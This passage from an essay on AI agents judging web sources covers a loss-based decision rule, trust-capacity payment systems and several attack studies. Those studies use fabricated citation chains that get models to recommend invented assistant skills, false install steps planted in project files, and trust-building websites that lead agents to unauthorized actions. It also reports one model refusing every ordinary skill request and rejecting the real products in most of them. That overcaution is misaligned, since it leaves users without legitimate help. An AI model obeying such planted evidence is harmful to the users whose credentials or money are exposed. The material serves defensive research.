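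Good newcomers could still rise fairly quickly. In a two-year simulation, excellent ones typically reached the middle of the ranking after 14 weeks. Authors whose good work went unrecognized for the first year needed about 71 weeks. When a tenth of readers' attention was reserved for the least-read papers, an average newcomer's paper had a 51% chance of being seen early, up from 5%. But attackers could exploit this reserve with fakes, as they could exploit the downloads that EigenTrust sets aside for newcomers, and Prost did not simulate this.

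MagMell was much worse at confirming honest criticism. It tests a criticism against how independent readers later respond to the paper, but criticized papers had only 1.4 such readers on average, compared with 79 for endorsed ones. As a result, it reached no verdict on 98% of honest criticisms. Fake web pages that few informed people read could escape correction for the same reason.

Taking the lowest score could also exclude newcomers, because they have no score on several measures. Prost ignores a missing score only if an attacker could not have made it disappear. An attacker can erase a bad record by taking a new name, so a missing record has to count against a source. But authors who have never reviewed a paper lose nothing for lacking a reviewing record. A search agent that followed this rule could not ignore a missing identity check, because any attacker can decline one. The employee's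 anonymous warning about program B would then score low, however well it did on the other measures.

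## Must an agent judge the source, or can it limit the loss?

An agent might not need to know who wrote a page if believing the page could do little harm. For example, the agent can try a backup program that may be fake, regardless of who wrote its reviews, if the program can access only a folder of test files.

OpenAI says that filtering what an agent reads from hostile web pages is not enough, and that builders should limit the effect of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed". According to Fortune (2025), the company also wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be completely solved. OpenAI was discussing commands planted in web pages, but it finds that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so its reasoning applies to false evidence too.

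The opposing view is that most of the harm comes from what people believe after reading an agent's answer. A builder can cap what an agent spends, but that doesn't protect a user who stops taking a medicine because of a false claim in the agent's answer.

### When an action is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is sound. Acting on it is better than doing nothing only if

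*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × loss

so *p* must exceed loss/(gain + loss). If a good backup program is worth $10 to the user and a malicious one would cost $500, *p* must exceed 500/510, or about 98%.

The source weight an agent needs therefore depends on what it is about to do. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and finds independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. Each source that recommends the program then multiplies the odds by four. With the gain held at $10 for simplicity, the requirements are:

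| What the agent does with the program | Loss if it is malicious | Probability needed | Independent sources needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs it on the office computer | $500 | 98% | 3 |
| Installs it on a spare computer with copies of a few files | $50 | 83% | 2 |
| Runs it in an isolated test environment | $5 | 33% | None |

If one company wrote all three reviews, they count as one source at most, and the probability is 80% instead of 98%. An agent that installs the program on the office computer then loses $92 on average, while one that uses the test environment still gains $7. Limiting the loss also makes errors in *p* matter less. Hardly any agent could reliably tell 97% from 99%, but that difference decides whether it should use the office computer.

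Checking first is often better than either acting or giving up. If the program has a 90% chance of being safe, installing it on the office computer loses $41 on average. If a $1 test always exposed a malicious program, testing first would gain $8 on average.

### Fabricated add-ons for AI assistants

In a smaller side experiment, Chen and colleagues tested recommendations that lead directly to an installation. They wrote ten requests for skills (add-on packages) for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw. The skills were for high-stakes work such as booking travel or running a payroll. They ran each request once with ordinary search results and once with three fabricated sources that recommended an invented skill.

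| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ordinary results: rejected OpenClaw or its real skills | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fabricated sources: gave the command to install the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.4-mini resisted nearly every attack in the main experiment, but here it probably had little relevant knowledge to rely on. A single page that imitated an institution fooled it in all four cases. Across every kind of attack on OpenClaw users, it accepted the invented skill in all 26 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted it in 25.

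Chen and colleagues used three fabricated sources for six requests about each of OpenClaw, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the 18 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

An agent that refused everything would match Claude's perfect record, so the record is less impressive than it looks. But Claude's caution did vary with the stakes. When the researchers changed four requests so that the skill would only read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped rejecting the real product, though it still gave no useful answer to three of the four. It also didn't reject anything real in three ordinary requests about Hermes Agent and eight about other developer tools, so its tendency to reject real products was partly specific to OpenClaw.

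With a gain of $10 and a loss of $500, accepting every skill is better than refusing every skill only if fewer than 2% are malicious. The real share can be much higher. *SkillGate* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a February 2026 campaign that put fake productivity skills in a registry called ClawHub to steal passwords and other credentials. Researchers reported 1,184 malicious packages, roughly 20% of the skills listed. At that rate, refusing every skill would be better, although users probably favor well-known skills rather than choosing at random.

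### Newer models and checks before installation

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested newer models on a related problem. The researchers put false installation instructions in a software project's own files and asked coding agents to set the project up. Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that lets the model run commands.

The agents almost always noticed obvious misspellings of package names, but most ignored where a package came from. GPT-5.5 caught an untrusted source in only 1 of 40 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 caught one such source in all 10 runs with Claude Code, a harness that pauses before running a command, but in only 9 of 30 runs with Copilot CLI, which doesn't pause. With a different source and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, Copilot CLI did better than Claude Code, so neither harness was safer in general.

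All nine combinations of model and harness installed package versions with known security flaws every time. With Claude Code, Opus 4.8 usually named the flaw, but only after installing the package. A late warning still helps if the flaw is dormant, but not if the package is malicious, because it can run its code during installation and read any passwords the agent has access to.

Bagmar and Saraf wrote a check in about 400 lines of ordinary code that holds back an installation command until it has verified the package's name, source and version. It caught 10 of 11 attacks and wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. The attack it missed was an error message that told the agent to install a real but unrelated package, but every model refused to install it. Bagmar and Saraf built the check with these attacks in mind, so it would probably do worse against new ones.

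A source with a good record can also be unsafe to obey. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built websites that gave a coding agent five pieces of correct, checkable help and then presented a harmful action as the next step. According to one site, an agent handling a travel reimbursement had to send a letter in the finance department's name to an outside mailbox. But the company's own process would have paid the money a day later without the letter.

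The attack succeeded in 86% of 56 simulated workplaces against GPT-5.5, 68% against GLM-5.3-Flash and 61% against Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers made up to two attempts per workplace and counted a success if either worked, which raises these figures. They also assumed the attacker knew the company's workflow.

Xu and colleagues' defense lets an agent use information from a web page but never treat the page as permission for a sensitive action. Before such an action, the defense checks where the request came from, whether the task needs the action and whether the user has allowed it. This cut the attacks' success rate to zero, and the agents still completed every task. However, the researchers had given every task a slower, safe route, which real tasks may lack.

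### Confirmation, reversible steps and human approval

As OpenAI points out, an agent that can use a browser can also send money or delete files. The simplest way to limit such losses is to withhold access. For example, OpenAI advises people to keep its browsing agent logged out of their accounts when a task, such as researching a vacation, doesn't require a login.

The agent can confirm facts such as a phone number or a payment address through a channel it knew before the search. For instance, it could take an airline's number from the airline's app and use search results only to find out which airline to call. An attacker who controls every search result still can't change the app. But official channels sometimes fail, and scammers benefit when they do, as in Marcia Hannon's case.

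If no such channel exists, the agent can start with steps it can undo. It could run the backup program on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, back up one folder and restore it, and then pay for a month instead of a year. These steps would expose a program that doesn't work, but an attacker could write one that does nothing harmful until it reaches the office computer.

OpenAI also has its agents ask a person before they send an email or complete a purchase. This helps only if the person knows something the agent doesn't. Hannon approved the scammers' charge herself because she believed she was dealing with the airline. A request for approval would be more useful if it also showed the evidence, for example that the agent found the number only on pages whose owners it could not identify.

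### How AgentValve limits payments

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, limits losses without identifying which sellers are fake. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others, and the system treats that amount as the capacity of a link. A buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of links with enough free capacity.

Suppose Ann trusts Ben for $12, Ben trusts Cara for $8, and Ann wants to buy a $5 service from Cara:

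1. Software outside the blockchain finds a path from Ann to Cara through Ben.
2. A program on the blockchain checks that both links have at least $5 free. It then sends Ann's money to Cara and reserves $5 of capacity on each link, so no other payment can use that capacity in the meantime.
3. Ann reports whether the service was good. Good feedback releases the reserved capacity and gives Ann a new $5 link to Cara. Bad feedback uses up the reserved capacity for good.

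| Stage | Free capacity, Ann to Ben | Free capacity, Ben to Cara | Direct link, Ann to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $12 | $8 | None |
| After the payment, before feedback | $7 | $3 | None |
| After good feedback | $12 | $8 | $5 |
| After neutral or no feedback | $12 | $8 | None |
| After bad feedback | $7 | $3 | None |

Cara receives the $5 immediately and keeps it even if Ann complains, because the system reserves trust, not money. The system limits how much sellers like Cara can take before they run out of capacity, but it doesn't refund victims.

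The first guarantee limits the total amount that honest buyers can have at risk with an attacker's sellers at any moment. That limit is the total capacity of the links from honest participants to those the attacker controls. Maximum flow limits a score in the same way, but here reservations also prevent two payments from using the same capacity. The second guarantee, described earlier, limits the damage from false complaints to a fixed multiple of what the attacker has paid honest participants. If a path can have at most *H* links, that multiple is *H* − 1, although Zhang and colleagues show that the true limit is *H* − 2 when *H* is three or more.

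The AgentValve tests used up to 10,000 fake identities behind a fixed set of links. If buyers had set their spending limits by the number or value of good ratings, 10,000 fakes would have put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one fake. Under AgentValve, the amount at risk did not change. This result follows from the theorem, so the tests mainly show that the software works as intended. They don't show how hard it is for an attacker to get links from honest participants.

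AgentValve controls those links at the start by assuming that the starting participants are honest. A new seller pays a nonrefundable entry fee equal to the capacity of the link it buys, so a fraudster who pays $100 to join can steal only $100 through that link. If a starting participant were dishonest, it could give an attacker capacity for free. So someone still has to judge a few sources, as with TrustRank's seeds.

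### What AgentValve costs and leaves open

Approving a payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21 over one link and, at the same prices, about $0.11 to $0.56 over eight. Feedback costs extra. These fees are small for a $100 purchase but large for the payments agents make now. The 66 million x402 payments used to test Anduin averaged about nine cents each. A cheaper blockchain would help, since posting a rating on Base costs about a twentieth as much as on Ethereum.

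Honest buyers and sellers may also lack a path between them. Zhang and colleagues built a network from real Ethereum payments among 1,055 owners of registered agents, and only 1.8% of the possible buyer-seller pairs had any path. When they tested 100 payments between connected pairs, AgentValve approved only half, even with eight paths of up to ten links each allowed. It approved every test payment in a much denser artificial network of 8,192 participants. AgentValve would therefore reject many legitimate sales in an early market, and new sellers would probably have the most trouble.

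The guarantee limits the money at risk at any one moment, not the total lost over time. If Ann does not notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the capacity becomes free again, and Cara can repeat the fraud. If Ann mistakenly reports good service, Cara gains capacity. Buyers of products that take years to test, such as backup software, would be especially exposed. A longer deadline would give buyers more time but would also tie up honest sellers' capacity for longer.

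An attacker can also tie up capacity on purpose by repeatedly making a payment and withholding feedback until the deadline. Zhang and colleagues suggest shorter paths and limits on simultaneous requests from participants with little trust from others, but have not solved the problem.

### Bazaar

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011), AgentValve's main forerunner, proposed a similar system for online marketplaces such as eBay. A link between two users has a capacity equal to the value of their past successful sales. Bazaar puts capacity on hold during a sale and treats feedback in nearly the same way as AgentValve. It guarantees that a fraudster cannot steal more than the total value of their successful sales with honest users, however many accounts they create. AgentValve adds one-way trust and removes the need for a company to run the market.

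Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of eBay data from the United Kingdom, with nearly nine million feedback entries. Bazaar would have wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of good sales, depending on the category. It would also have flagged about £165,000 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total value of such sales. Some of the buyers who left negative feedback may have been disappointed rather than defrauded. The error rates cover only users with at least five transactions in the period, and Bazaar would probably have flagged a larger share of newcomers' sales.

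Post and colleagues suggest that, instead of blocking a flagged sale, a market could require insurance or an escrow service that holds the payment until the goods arrive. However, eBay's recommended escrow service charged at least $22 at the time, and the average sale in their data was about £14.

### Delay and many small losses

Limits slow an agent down. If a person has to approve 50 actions a day and spends 30 seconds on each, the approvals take 25 minutes, and the person may start to approve everything without reading. The decision rule reduces this problem because the agent needs approval only when the possible loss is large compared with the gain. In the reimbursement example, refusing the website's shortcut delayed the payment by one day, which was a small loss compared with sending an unauthorized letter.

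A more serious objection is that an attacker can take a little from many people. If a million agents each have a $5 limit, a fake seller can collect $5 million without exceeding any agent's limit. This has happened with human buyers. Post and colleagues describe a fraudster who opened 260 eBay accounts and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people, or less than $145 each on average.

A limit on each seller's total sales works better here than a limit on each buyer's spending. AgentValve and Bazaar set broader limits that cover all of an attacker's identities together, so opening 260 accounts would not have raised the total. An agent provider could similarly limit what all its agents together may spend with a new seller until buyers have had time to complain. That limit would also delay an honest seller whose product became popular overnight.

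### Advice that no spending limit covers

Many harmful answers involve no payment by the agent. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the citation chains succeeded 23% of the time on health questions, 18% on finance questions and 42% on legal questions, averaged over 13 models. One of the invented products was a supplement for type 2 diabetes. A spending limit of $30 might allow one bottle, but the price is a poor measure of the harm if the user takes the supplement instead of an effective treatment.

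Even failed attacks can influence advice. On finance questions where the models did not recommend the attacker's product, the answers of 11 of the 13 models moved toward the attacker's position on average.

Defenders of limits can reply that giving advice is also an action, so the decision rule applies to it. If sound health advice is worth $100 to a user and bad advice could cost $100,000, *p* must exceed 99.9%. Web reviews will rarely justify that much confidence, so the agent should refer the user to a doctor or an official guideline. Adding "consult your doctor" to a recommendation is a weaker safeguard, and Chen and colleagues counted such answers as successful attacks. But under a strict rule, people who cannot see a doctor would get no answer, and some would rely on something worse.

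The loss from misleading political advice is harder to limit because one misleading answer does very little damage to the person who asked. A rule that weighs gains and losses for each user would allow that answer, even if a million like it could change an election. The company that provides the agent could consider all the answers together and allow only official sources for questions such as where and when to vote. But no official source ranks candidates by how much they care about affordability. An agent that ranks them using the Kalamazoo Beacon has to decide how much weight to give a newspaper that covers only one candidate.
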